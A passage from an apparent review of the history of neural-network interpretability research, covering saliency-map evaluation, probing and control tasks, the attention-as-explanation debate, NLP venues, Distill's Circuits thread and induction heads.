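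Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map should stay partly the same when a network's upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output, however random the layers above. When they hid parts of pictures without retraining the network, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly beat the plain derivative and integrated gradients. LRP works backwards from the output score, dividing it among the units of each layer. Most of these researchers had helped invent LRP and so had an interest in defending it, but that doesn't affect their argument about random layers, which is mathematical.

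Guided backpropagation kept the same map even after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised every layer, which the argument about lower layers cannot explain. On ordinary photographs, their warning about that method seems right to me only in the modest sense that a convincing picture is no evidence that the method has used what the network learned. The test is much less reliable for ranking the methods that pass.

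ROAR has the opposite bias. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out that the retrained network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that the shape of the deleted area greatly affects accuracy. They compared two kinds of deletion that use no information about a network. On a set of bird photographs, deleting half the pixels at random left an accuracy of 71 per cent, while deleting one random rectangle of the same area left 28 per cent.

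Song and colleagues then blurred existing maps. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved 78 of 81 scores on ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce such distortions. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared seemed to remove whole objects, so some of these methods' large lead may come from the compact shape of the regions they mark for removal.

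Suppose an image has two pixels and the first alone determines its label. If a rule always deletes the first pixel, a new network trained on the remaining data can't learn the label. The rule therefore gets a perfect score, even though it uses no information from the network it is supposed to explain.

### Whether explanations helped people

Controlled studies with people avoid some of these problems, because they measure whether an explanation is useful. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked 32 students to predict a model's outputs, showed them explanations of other examples, and then asked them to predict again. They collected more than 2,100 responses on five explanation methods. For a model that predicted people's income from census-style records, LIME raised the students' accuracy by 11.25 percentage points from an average of about 71 per cent, with a margin of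 error of nearly 9 points. For a model that classified film reviews, the gain was 1 point, well within the margin of error. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped, and DARPA had found much the same for user satisfaction.

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) ran a larger study on photographs, with 320 lay users. Each user saw a picture, the classifier's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. On a deliberately difficult mix of ImageNet pictures, users without an explanation were right 72.4 per cent of the time and users with Grad-CAM 72.6 per cent. Users who saw the three most similar training pictures from the predicted class reached 76.1 per cent. On dog breeds, one type of heat map lowered accuracy from 61.7 to 56.7 per cent.

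The maps did better when Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the results to match the usual mix of ImageNet pictures. Accuracy was then 84.8 per cent with the confidence score alone and up to 88.8 per cent with a heat map. But a map that highlighted the most conspicuous object without using the classifier also helped users, so part of the benefit may come from directing their attention to the object.

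Saliency maps can reveal a fault that people then fail to act on. For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a network on images of birds against sky and dogs against bamboo. The network learned the backgrounds, and the maps highlighted them. But when 54 participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a model for sale, the median for integrated gradients was 3 for both the faulty model and a normal one. With the other two kinds of map, the median was 4 for the normal model and 2 for the faulty one. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports that the methods work poorly in the hardest case, when nobody suspects the fault beforehand.

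### Rudin's alternative

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thought better saliency maps were the wrong goal. She argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that courts and hospitals should use models people can follow directly, such as short scoring rules, instead of opaque models with explanations attached.

The argument is that an explanation simpler than the model must sometimes differ from it, since otherwise the explanation could replace the model, and that the opaque model may be unnecessary in the first place. Rudin and colleagues added in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that a dataset often allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and that some of these may be interpretable. A plausible explanation can then do harm, because it lends authority to the opaque model and nobody looks for an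 interpretable one.

One reply is that users may not understand a model that is meant to be interpretable. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, repeats Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had tested such a claim in four experiments with 3,800 participants, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). Participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help, and some saw the model's formula while others saw only its predictions.

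People who saw a formula with two inputs were better at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely when those predictions were good. In the first two experiments, people who saw a formula corrected the model less when it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The difference nearly vanished when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, which suggests that the formula had distracted them. The participants were lay people guessing prices, so a judge using a scoring rule might do better.

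The survey's other reply is that researchers can apply after-the-fact methods to models that already exist. Rudin's case is strongest for tabular data, where simple models can match complex ones. It is less useful to someone who must examine a large network that a company has already built.

### Benchmark suites and their disagreements

By 2022 researchers had so many tests that they began to package them. Anna Hedström and colleagues released Quantus, a software library that groups its metrics under six headings, and Chirag Agarwal and colleagues released OpenXAI, which combines datasets, trained models and public leaderboards. The main properties they score are these:

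- **Faithfulness:** hiding the pixels with the highest scores should change the output most.
- **Robustness,** or stability: similar inputs should get similar explanations.
- **Localisation:** the marked area should overlap with the object.
- **Complexity:** an explanation should be sparse enough to read.
- **Randomisation:** the explanation should change when the weights do.

Quantus covers all five, as well as formal axioms. OpenXAI concentrates on faithfulness and stability, and adds fairness, which is whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people.

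Some of these properties conflict. A method that gives every picture the same map is perfectly stable but completely unfaithful. Even among tests of faithfulness, the ranking of methods can change with what researchers put in place of a hidden pixel, whether they retrain the model, and whether they count negative scores. Guided backpropagation came last of the three standard methods in ROAR's 90 per cent test on ImageNet, but beat the other two when Binder and colleagues hid patches without retraining.

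Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, had already found such metrics statistically unreliable and warned against trusting the rankings. The scores are also a poor guide to how useful the maps are. When Nguyen and colleagues compared three localisation metrics with the accuracy of people using the maps, the highest correlation was 0.22. A speech-recognition contest can count wrong words against a transcript, but there is no comparable record of the reasons for a network's answer, except in artificial tasks built so that only one reason is possible.

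### What researchers did next

Failed tests alone did not steer attribution research, as people call work on saliency maps and similar scores. The field did not shrink after 2018, and by 2021, according to Nguyen and colleagues, hundreds of papers had proposed, discussed or used such methods. ROAR gave researchers a new score to report. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), for example, introduced a method that scored slightly below Grad-CAM on ROAR. The researchers suspected that smoothness was the reason, smoothed their own maps, and closed the gap. The experiment was fair, and it also showed how easily one could raise the score without explaining the network any better.

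Confidence in saliency maps fell. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes "a profound degree of pessimism" about after-the-fact explanations, in medicine and beyond. Saphra and Wiegreffe list the 2018 sanity checks among the criticisms that were building up when Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability". The tests probably helped Olah's group win an audience, but the group's work was already under way. Kim had also begun to look inside networks before the sanity checks came out. In 2018, Kim and colleagues published a method that finds a direction in a network's activations for a concept such as "striped" and measures how much the concept affects a class score.

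Derivatives themselves came back as a tool for finding circuits. To learn whether an internal part matters, researchers can run a network on one input, swap in that part's activation from a second input, and see how the output changes. Testing thousands of parts this way takes thousands of runs. The approximation that Simonyan and colleagues had applied to pixels is far cheaper:

change in output ≈ (*a*′ − *a*) · ∂*S*/∂*a*

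Here *a* is the part's activation on the first input, *a*′ is its activation on the second, and *S* is the output score. Two ordinary runs and one pass of backpropagation give an estimate for every part. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, popularised the technique in 2023 as attribution patching. Later versions average the derivative over several steps, as integrated gradients does. Researchers can check the estimates by making the swap for the parts with the highest estimates, without training a new network.

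By 2026 the two lines of work also shared venues. That year, Song and colleagues presented their criticism of ROAR at ICML's workshop on mechanistic interpretability. Their reason was that people who search for circuits now rely on attribution. All their experiments were on image classifiers.

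## 2018–2023: Language researchers build their own workshop and conference track

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) mostly stayed out of the argument over saliency maps because they wanted to know what neural networks had learned about language. Older language software relied on grammatical information, such as parts of speech, that people had defined and could inspect. Neural networks outperformed that software without being given this information. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, describe much of the research that followed as an attempt to understand how networks capture these older concepts.

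Saphra and Wiegreffe trace focused studies of this kind back to 2016 and recall that many of the researchers had trouble finding an audience. That changed in October 2018, when EMNLP, one of the two leading NLP conferences along with ACL, hosted the first BlackboxNLP workshop. In *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019), the organisers, Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, report that the workshop received 75 submissions and that more than 600 EMNLP attendees signed up for it.

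Many of the experiments resembled psychology more than engineering. English speakers can say "I did not eat any cookies" but not "I ate any cookies", and Jumelet and Hupkes tested whether a language model, a network trained to predict words, had learned this restriction on "any". It had, but it did worse when the word that permits "any", here "not", was further away. Ravfogel and colleagues trained networks to predict verb agreement in Basque and got much lower accuracy than earlier studies had found for English. These researchers were studying what networks can learn about language, not explaining decisions to users such as DARPA's analysts.

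The organisers worried about evaluation because researchers had no agreed way to compare methods of analysis, and some only checked whether their results matched existing intuitions. Alishahi and colleagues wanted quantitative tests and shared benchmarks, partly so that mainstream NLP would accept the field.

### What a probe can and cannot show

The workshop's best-known tool was the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. A linear probe takes a word's activations *h*, computes scores for the possible labels as *Ah* + *b*, and picks the label with the highest score. The language model's weights stay fixed.

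Giulianelli and colleagues won the workshop's best paper award for a study of how a language model tracks whether a subject is singular or plural until it reaches the verb. They used probes to read this information from the model's activations. When a probe gave the wrong answer, they nudged the activations in the direction that would have corrected the probe, and the model's own predictions improved. This is better evidence than probe accuracy alone because it suggests that the model used the information.

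Zhang and Bowman presented a less encouraging result at the same workshop. They found that a probe could identify parts of speech quite accurately from the activations of a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about grammar. They argued that even a random network passes on which words are nearby. A probe that can recognise the word "dog" can learn from its own training examples that "dog" is usually a noun, without getting any grammar from the network.

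Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this problem. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 used for parts of speech. "Dog" might become an adverb, and it would then be an adverb in every sentence. There is no rule to discover, so a probe can learn the tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then compared the two accuracies:

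selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The researchers tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A multilayer probe is a small neural network, and its number of hidden units limits how complicated a rule it can learn.

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
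| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes score within 0.1 percentage points of each other on the real task. But the large multilayer probe also learned random tags for most words, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is much weaker evidence of what ELMo had learned. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs and units in training, was the most popular way to keep probes simple, but it did not reliably help.

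The choice of measure could also change a scientific conclusion. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 per cent) than on its second (96.6 per cent), which suggested that the first layer represented parts of speech slightly better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0 on the first. The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer because words are easier to tell apart there. Hewitt and Liang left open which layer represents parts of speech better.

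Selectivity is also an imperfect measure, because the control score depends on the model's activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that gets answers from the language model itself, through a prompt, instead of from a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48 per cent on a control task with random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a model's representations cannot help a probe predict random tags.

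A selective probe also does not show whether the model uses the property the probe detects. Elazar and colleagues later removed a property from a model's activations and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. They found that a probe's accuracy in detecting a property did not indicate how much the model relied on it.

Even so, researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, presents them as a baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to activations taken from a model's step-by-step reasoning. Its probes predict whether copying such an activation into another run will help the model reach the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could predict well from position alone. The control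 therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 probes in the main comparison outperform it. Control tasks may have lasted partly because they take little compute. They require training only a second small probe, whereas ROAR required training thousands of image classifiers.

### Does attention explain a prediction?

Many language models seemed to come with a saliency map built in. An attention mechanism combines the activations *h*₁, *h*₂, … of the words in a text into a weighted average:

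output = α₁*h*₁ + α₂*h*₂ + …

The weights α are never negative and add up to 1, and the model computes new ones for each text. Researchers often coloured the words by weight and presented the picture as an explanation of the model's answer.

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. The weights agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, namely the derivative of the output with respect to the word and the effect of leaving the word out. When they shuffled the weights, the output often barely changed. They could usually also find a very different set of weights that gave almost the same prediction.

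Suppose, for example, that a classifier reads "awful film", and each word's activation would raise the score for "negative" by 3 at full weight. With weights of 0.9 on "awful" and 0.1 on "film", the total is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 3. Swapping the weights leaves the total at 3, but the coloured picture now highlights "film" instead of "awful". Activations in a recurrent network often overlap like this because each word's activation also carries information about the words around it.

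Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith reached a similar conclusion the same year by setting the largest attention weights to zero and checking whether the model changed its answer. The weights gave some indication of which parts of the input mattered, but rankings based on derivatives often predicted the changes better.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied with *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights after training, one text at a time, while the rest of the model had learned to work with the original weights. Finding alternative weights for each text did not show that a model could have learned them. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to give similar predictions with different attention. They then put the weights from the ordinary and alternative models into a simple classifier that saw each word without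 its context. The ordinary weights helped this classifier more, so they contained information about which words mattered. On some datasets, however, a model with equal weights for every word did almost as well as one with learned attention, so there was little for attention to explain.

The disagreement was partly about what counts as an explanation. If an explanation must be the only account that fits the prediction, attention usually fails. Wiegreffe and Pinter thought a plausible account could be useful even if others existed. That standard may suit a user who wants to check an answer, but it is too weak for a researcher who wants to know which words caused the answer. A coloured picture of attention weights is poor evidence of which words did.

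Researchers kept studying attention after the argument. In BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, they found links between attention and grammar, both by correlation and by intervening in the model. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that mechanistic researchers later went back to presenting attention patterns as saliency maps, but more often checked them with experiments.

### ERASER

In 2020, Jay DeYoung and colleagues, including Jain and Wallace, released ERASER, an NLP benchmark for rationales, which are explanations that consist of selected passages. It contains seven datasets in which people marked the text that supports each correct answer. One group of scores measures how closely a model's rationales match the human ones.

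Such agreement is poor evidence of faithfulness, as Alishahi and colleagues had already warned. ERASER therefore has two further scores, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the answer it chose for the full text:

comprehensiveness = *p*(full text) − *p*(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = *p*(full text) − *p*(rationale alone)

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.90 that a film review is negative. The probability falls to 0.30 without the rationale and to 0.85 with only the rationale. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.60, so the rationale contained much of the information the model used. Sufficiency is the second drop, 0.05, and a low score is good here because it means that removing the rest of the review barely changed the probability.

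These two scores have the same problem as tests that delete pixels. A review with missing sentences may differ from the text the model was trained on, and the probability may fall partly for that reason. The benchmark also covered only part of the community's work. It did not help researchers compare two probes or determine what information a model had encoded about Basque verbs.

### A track at the main conference

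ACL introduced a track called "Interpretability and Analysis of Models for NLP" in 2020, and EMNLP has had one since the same year. Chai, Schluter and Tetreault (2020) wrote in *ACL2020 Program Co-Chairs Report* that ACL added the track because understanding how the best models behave becomes critical as researchers push for higher performance.

A track changes who judges a paper, because ACL reviewers mostly worked within a single track. ACL looked for at least one senior area chair for each track, who selected a team of area chairs. Previously, a probing paper might have gone to a track such as machine learning for NLP, which had 296 submissions in 2020, and its reviewers might have expected the method to improve a model's accuracy. Reviewers who know probing are more likely to accept an analysis as a contribution in itself and to notice a missing control task, but they may also share the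 blind spots of their specialty.

The chairs moved between 500 and 600 of the 3,429 submissions to a different track because the authors had chosen an unsuitable one. Chai and colleagues suggested abolishing tracks and drawing reviewers for each paper from the whole conference.

In its first year, ACL's interpretability track accepted 29 of 95 papers, or 30.5 per cent. The rate for the whole conference was 22.7 per cent, or 25.2 per cent excluding papers that authors withdrew or chairs rejected without review. At the second rate, the track would have accepted 24 papers, and the difference of five could easily be chance. But all four tracks that ACL introduced that year had above-average acceptance rates, and together they accepted 71 of 216 papers, or 32.9 per cent, which is less likely to be chance. Reviewers may have been generous to new subjects, or the submissions may have been better.

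A conference track affects careers mainly by changing how employers see the work, because hiring and promotion committees generally give more credit for a main-conference paper than for a workshop paper. With a regular track, a doctoral student could plan a thesis around interpretability and expect suitable reviewers every year, and a supervisor could describe the subject as an established specialty. These benefits are plausible, but nobody appears to have measured them.

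The track was mostly a response to existing interest. Interpretability researchers could already get prominent work accepted at the main NLP conferences. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks and the three main papers in the attention dispute all appeared there in 2019, the year before the track began. Hundreds of people had also come to the researchers' workshop.

It may still have helped the subject grow. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) count 90 interpretability papers at ACL and EMNLP in 2020 and 160 in 2023, a rise of 77.8 per cent and the fastest growth of any track that had existed since 2020. Part of the increase may come from their counting a 2023 EMNLP track on "Language Modeling and Analysis of Language Models" as interpretability.

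The workshop's proceedings did not grow in the same way. The ACL Anthology, an online archive of NLP papers, lists 29 papers for *BlackboxNLP* in 2019, 44 in 2021 and 30 in 2023, so the growth in full papers was evidently at the main conferences. These counts understate the workshop's activity, because its call for papers also invites short non-archival abstracts, which do not appear in the proceedings. Yonatan Belinkov, one of the workshop's founders, wrote in 2023 that it had been the largest workshop in NLP for several years. It was still running in 2026.

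The new track is only one possible cause of the field's growth. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the growth coincided with the spread of transformers, the type of network behind BERT and today's chatbots. Transformers soon led the rankings on standard language tasks, and many researchers wanted to know why they worked. That interest would have produced more papers even without the track, though fewer of them might have reached the main conferences.

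### How much other researchers used the work

Critics said that interpretability research had little effect on how people built language models. Mosbach and colleagues tested this with a citation analysis and a survey. They started with 9,248 papers published at ACL and EMNLP between 2018 and 2023, then added the papers that cited them or were cited by them, for a total of 185,384. Between March and June 2024 they surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61 per cent of whom did not work on interpretability. They defined interpretability research broadly, as any research that aims at a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or work internally.

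A few famous papers attract most of a field's citations, so averages can mislead. Mosbach and colleagues therefore used the citation success index, the probability that a random paper from one group has more citations than a random paper from another group in the same year. If two interpretability papers have 10 and 2 citations and two translation papers have 5 and 1, the interpretability paper has more citations in three of the four possible pairings, and the index is 75 per cent. The actual index for interpretability against machine translation was 57.1 per cent in 2023. Only the ethics and large language model tracks did better than interpretability that year.

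Among ACL and EMNLP papers whose tracks were known, 63 per cent of the citations to interpretability papers came from other tracks. That share was not unusual compared with other tracks. In the large language model track, 11.2 per cent of references were to interpretability papers, compared with 1.3 per cent in sentiment analysis, which classifies the opinions in a text.

The survey answers were also favourable. Of the 138 respondents, 133 called interpretability work important, and 60 per cent of those who did not work on interpretability said it gave them research ideas. Most respondents thought progress in NLP over the previous five years would have been slower without it, but still possible. They valued it most for research on bias and reasoning, which 72 per cent and 63 per cent respectively said it was very important for. Thirty-one per cent said it was not important for engineering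 large language models.

The most cited papers outside interpretability show a similar pattern. Mosbach and colleagues checked the top 50 for references to interpretability work, counting only those that Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, labels "highly influential". They found none in 28 of the papers and at least one in the other 22, so the critics were wrong to deny any influence. Among 456 outside papers that drew heavily on one of the ten most cited interpretability papers, over a third proposed new methods, including ways to reduce bias. Researchers seem to have used interpretability findings more for particular problems than for building the most successful models.

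Respondents who worked on interpretability, read more of it or often used its concepts all rated its effect on progress in NLP lower than the others did. They may have had a more accurate view. Mosbach and colleagues suggest another explanation, that outsiders see mainly the famous papers while specialists also read the ordinary ones.

When survey respondents described what was missing, 25 per cent of their answers mentioned a unified picture of how models work. The next most common gaps were practical use, improvements to models and advice that others could act on. In a tenth of the answers, respondents said that researchers still had no agreed, reliable methods. The organisers had also complained of this after the first BlackboxNLP.

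The citation results depend on an imperfect classifier, which guessed the track of papers outside ACL and EMNLP from their titles and abstracts. Its F1 score across all categories was 0.61, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of guesses that are right with the share of true cases found. On papers that people had labelled by hand, the classifier was right every time it labelled a paper as interpretability, but it found only 42 per cent of the interpretability papers. Mosbach and colleagues argue that this makes their positive results conservative. However, it may inflate the count of citations from outside the field, because an interpretability paper that the classifier misses can be counted as an outside one. The 63 per cent figure avoids this problem because it uses only papers with known tracks.

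The survey is weak in a different way, because respondents chose to take part after seeing it on mailing lists, on social media or through the researchers' own networks, so people who liked interpretability were probably more likely to answer. Doctoral students made up 41 per cent of the sample, while only five respondents were full professors and one was a practitioner who did no research. We can therefore learn less from the near-unanimous view that the work is important than from the disagreement about where it helps.

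The initial set of papers also excluded BlackboxNLP, machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR, online forums and company blogs. Until mid-2023 most mechanistic researchers published on forums and blogs, and some language researchers later accused them of rediscovering old results. The study therefore provides little evidence about the mechanistic researchers' influence, although some respondents named blog posts that had affected their work. The study also covers only NLP. Calderon and Reichart (2025), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, used a language model to sort thousands of papers from several fields and found that researchers outside NLP rarely used explanations of a model's internal components.

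Some respondents thought usefulness was the wrong measure. "Without it, we're not doing science," one wrote of interpretability work. Another wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me." A third complained that the survey asked only whether the work helped, not whether the same time and money might have achieved more elsewhere. Another blamed the field's idea of utility on "extrinsic sociological factors in the broader field of AI". Mosbach and colleagues sympathised, and expected that NLP might come to value performance less and qualities such as fairness and robustness more.

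## 2017–2022: Circuits research in an online journal and on company sites

While language researchers were establishing themselves at existing conferences, a smaller group working mainly on images started its own journal. Shan Carter and Chris Olah, both at Google Brain, launched Distill in March 2017 in collaboration with OpenAI, DeepMind and others. In the announcement, *Distill* (2017), they argued that helping people understand results is a central part of science.

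### A journal with no word limit

Distill published its articles as web pages, often with diagrams that readers could manipulate. Reviewers considered how well an article communicated, as well as whether it was accurate and would advance discussion in the field. Distill made the reviews of published articles public and set no word limit. It warned authors that an outstanding article often took more than 100 hours. *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (2020) was deleted and restarted from scratch a couple of times, its author recalls. Olah told the author that the journal prioritized questions about the science of deep learning because there is "so much more to a neural network than its test loss", meaning its error on new data.

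By August 2018 the journal Distill had published 12 papers and attracted over a million readers (Distill, 2018). Its volunteer editors could spend 20 to 80 hours helping with a single article, so the journal could not grow quickly.

Olah also helped endow a prize for clear explanations, and Distill expected to give each winner $10,000. The other funders were DeepMind, the foundation Open Philanthropy, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jeff Dean of Google. Open Philanthropy gave $25,000 of the $125,000 total, partly to foster a culture of fully understanding machine-learning systems, and classed the grant as work on risks from advanced AI. The prize drew 59 submissions, but nobody had won it by August 2018. Olah began using neurons' weights to trace how they compute that year, so the prize is unlikely to have prompted the work.

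### Pictures of what a neuron detects

One of the journal's early articles, *Feature Visualization* (2017), distinguished feature visualisation from attribution, which is the purpose of saliency maps. Feature visualisation shows what kind of picture would activate a chosen neuron most strongly.

The procedure starts with a picture *I* of random noise. Researchers compute how the neuron's activation *a* changes with each pixel, adjust all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeat:

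new *I* = *I* + *s* · ∂*a*/∂*I*

Here *s* is a small step size. Feature visualisation uses the derivative hundreds of times to build a new picture, while a saliency map displays the same kind of derivative once, for a real photograph.

Without restrictions, the procedure mostly produces fine-grained noise that activates the neuron. Researchers therefore penalise noisy pictures, shift and rotate the picture between steps, or use a second model that has learned what photographs look like. These restrictions make the result easier to recognise, but they also influence what the viewer sees. When a second model is used, it may be unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study.

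Researchers could instead search a dataset for the photographs that most activate a neuron. If many of them show clocks, the neuron might detect clocks or only curves, and a generated picture can help tell which. A single generated picture can also mislead. One neuron's picture looked like the top of a dog's head, but more varied pictures showed that the neuron responded mostly to fur texture, and one photograph in the dataset that activated it showed a spoon. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars, which suggested that single neurons might be the wrong units to study.

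### The Circuits thread

In March 2020 Olah, by then at OpenAI, and his colleagues began a series of Distill articles called the Circuits thread. They chose InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons, and set out to understand its neurons and the connections between them. In the opening essay, *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims that they called speculative:

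- **Features:** the basic units of a network are features, which correspond to directions in its activations, and people can understand them.
- **Circuits:** weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand.
- **Universality:** similar features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks.

Of its claims, "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" had the least evidence for universality. It reported curve detectors and a few other simple features in several image classifiers, but described this evidence as anecdotal.

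One of their circuits detects cars. An earlier layer contains neurons for windows and for wheels. The car neuron has positive weights for windows in the upper part of the region it covers and for wheels in the lower part. In a simplified version, each feature has the value 1 when it is present in the right place and 0 otherwise:

car = max(0, windows above + wheels below − 1)

An ordinary car gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A picture with only wheels gives 1 − 1 = 0, and an upside-down car gives −1, which the function turns into 0. Someone who understands the circuit can therefore predict what would happen if they changed a weight. Olah and colleagues considered it an important advantage of circuits that such predictions can be proved wrong.

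The thread's most detailed work concerned neurons that detect curves. Each one receives input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. The weights from a simpler detector with the same orientation form a five-by-five grid, in which the positive values trace a curve, so the later neuron responds when the earlier detector detects a piece of curve at each point along that line. Earlier detectors with the opposite orientation suppress the later neuron through negative weights.

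For *Curve Detectors*, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 pictures by hand without seeing how strongly one curve-detecting neuron had responded to them. Strong responses matched the pictures he had labelled as curves, but the neuron also responded to many pictures in which he had seen none. When the researchers visualised the earlier features behind these responses, they noticed subtle curves and suggested that the neuron was better than a person at finding them. They may have been right, but they settled a disagreement between their theory and their labels in favour of the theory, using a visualisation they again had to judge by eye.

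Two other tests are more convincing. The researchers drew artificial curves and measured how the response changed with angle and radius. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then set the weights of a small network by hand, following their own account of the circuit. Its neurons responded to artificial curves much as InceptionV1's did. An account that lets people rebuild a mechanism probably captures most of it, though the original neuron may still have some rare second function.

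### Why Olah called it "mechanistic"

Shortly before Olah left Google Brain, a senior colleague told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". The colleague had lost faith in the subject because of saliency maps, several of which failed tests in 2018. Citing Olah's posts, Saphra and Wiegreffe report that he wanted such sceptics to realise that his work was different and take a second look. When he started OpenAI's interpretability team, he used "mechanistic interpretability" to describe the goal of understanding how a network's weights correspond to algorithms.

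The term therefore helped Olah persuade colleagues, but it also marked a real difference. A saliency map concerns one prediction about one picture, while the account of the car neuron is meant to hold for any picture. The two approaches still overlapped, since *Curve Detectors* used attribution to find out why particular photographs activated a neuron. Attribution is straightforward within a single layer, because each input contributes its activation times its weight to the neuron's weighted sum.

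### From the journal to a company site

Distill stopped accepting submissions in July 2021. Its editors had founded it so that people who wrote unconventional articles could get academic credit for them. After four years, they explained in Distill (2021), they no longer thought this worked. In their experience, open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and conservative ones ignored them even when they appeared in a journal. The main limits on the supply of articles were the amount of work and the rare mix of scientific and design skills they required.

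The editors' role had also been awkward, because they mentored authors whose work they might then have to reject. They wrote many of the articles, which critics saw as self-promotion, so they had turned down some articles by editors that they thought would benefit readers. Several volunteers had burned out. The editors now expected most such work to appear on authors' own websites.

This is unusually direct testimony that a venue failed to change academic incentives, but the editors were exhausted when they gave it and could not know what authors would have written without the journal. Besides academic credit, Distill gave the Circuits thread access to the journal's open chat group, where outsiders could suggest articles and ask for small projects. The group had more than 600 members by January 2021.

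Several of the researchers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, a new AI company, and began the Transformer Circuits thread on a separate website in 2021. There they could publish articles of any length as quickly as they liked. Later they also posted preliminary work, and in *Circuits Updates* (2024) Anthropic asks readers to treat it like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Distill's editors had pointed out a drawback of this arrangement. Readers may credit an article to the organisation whose site it appears on, which can make outside researchers less willing to collaborate.

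### Induction heads

The new thread was about transformers, in which each layer contains several attention mechanisms called heads. In very small models, the researchers found pairs of heads that continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a model has read the sequence ABABA, where each letter stands for a token, a word or piece of a word:

1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each position information about the token just before it. Both Bs now carry the information "preceded by A".
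2. The current token is the final A. A head in a later layer, the induction head, searches for positions marked "preceded by A" and finds the two Bs.
3. The induction head copies what it has found, which makes the model more likely to predict B.

The same steps work for any two tokens, even a pair that never appeared together in the training data. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore tested heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current one earlier in the sequence and raised that token's score.

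Researchers proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a language model's ability to predict text better as it reads more of it. They measured this ability by subtracting the prediction error at the 50th token from the error at the 500th. They studied 34 transformers during training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, just as induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the design so that the heads could form earlier or later, the timing of the improvement shifted in the same way.

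In small attention-only models, switching off the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, which is strong evidence that the heads cause it. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlations, and they acknowledged that something else changing at the same point in training could explain them. They published anyway, partly to establish a norm of reporting evidence that was not fully conclusive.

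Later researchers made parts of the argument more rigorous. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests of newer models on an artificial prediction task with all their induction heads switched off. The performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, while that of a model with 3 billion fell sharply but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer mathematically and found that the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the input length. Neither result shows that induction heads explain most of what large models learn from ordinary text.

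### Superposition in a toy model

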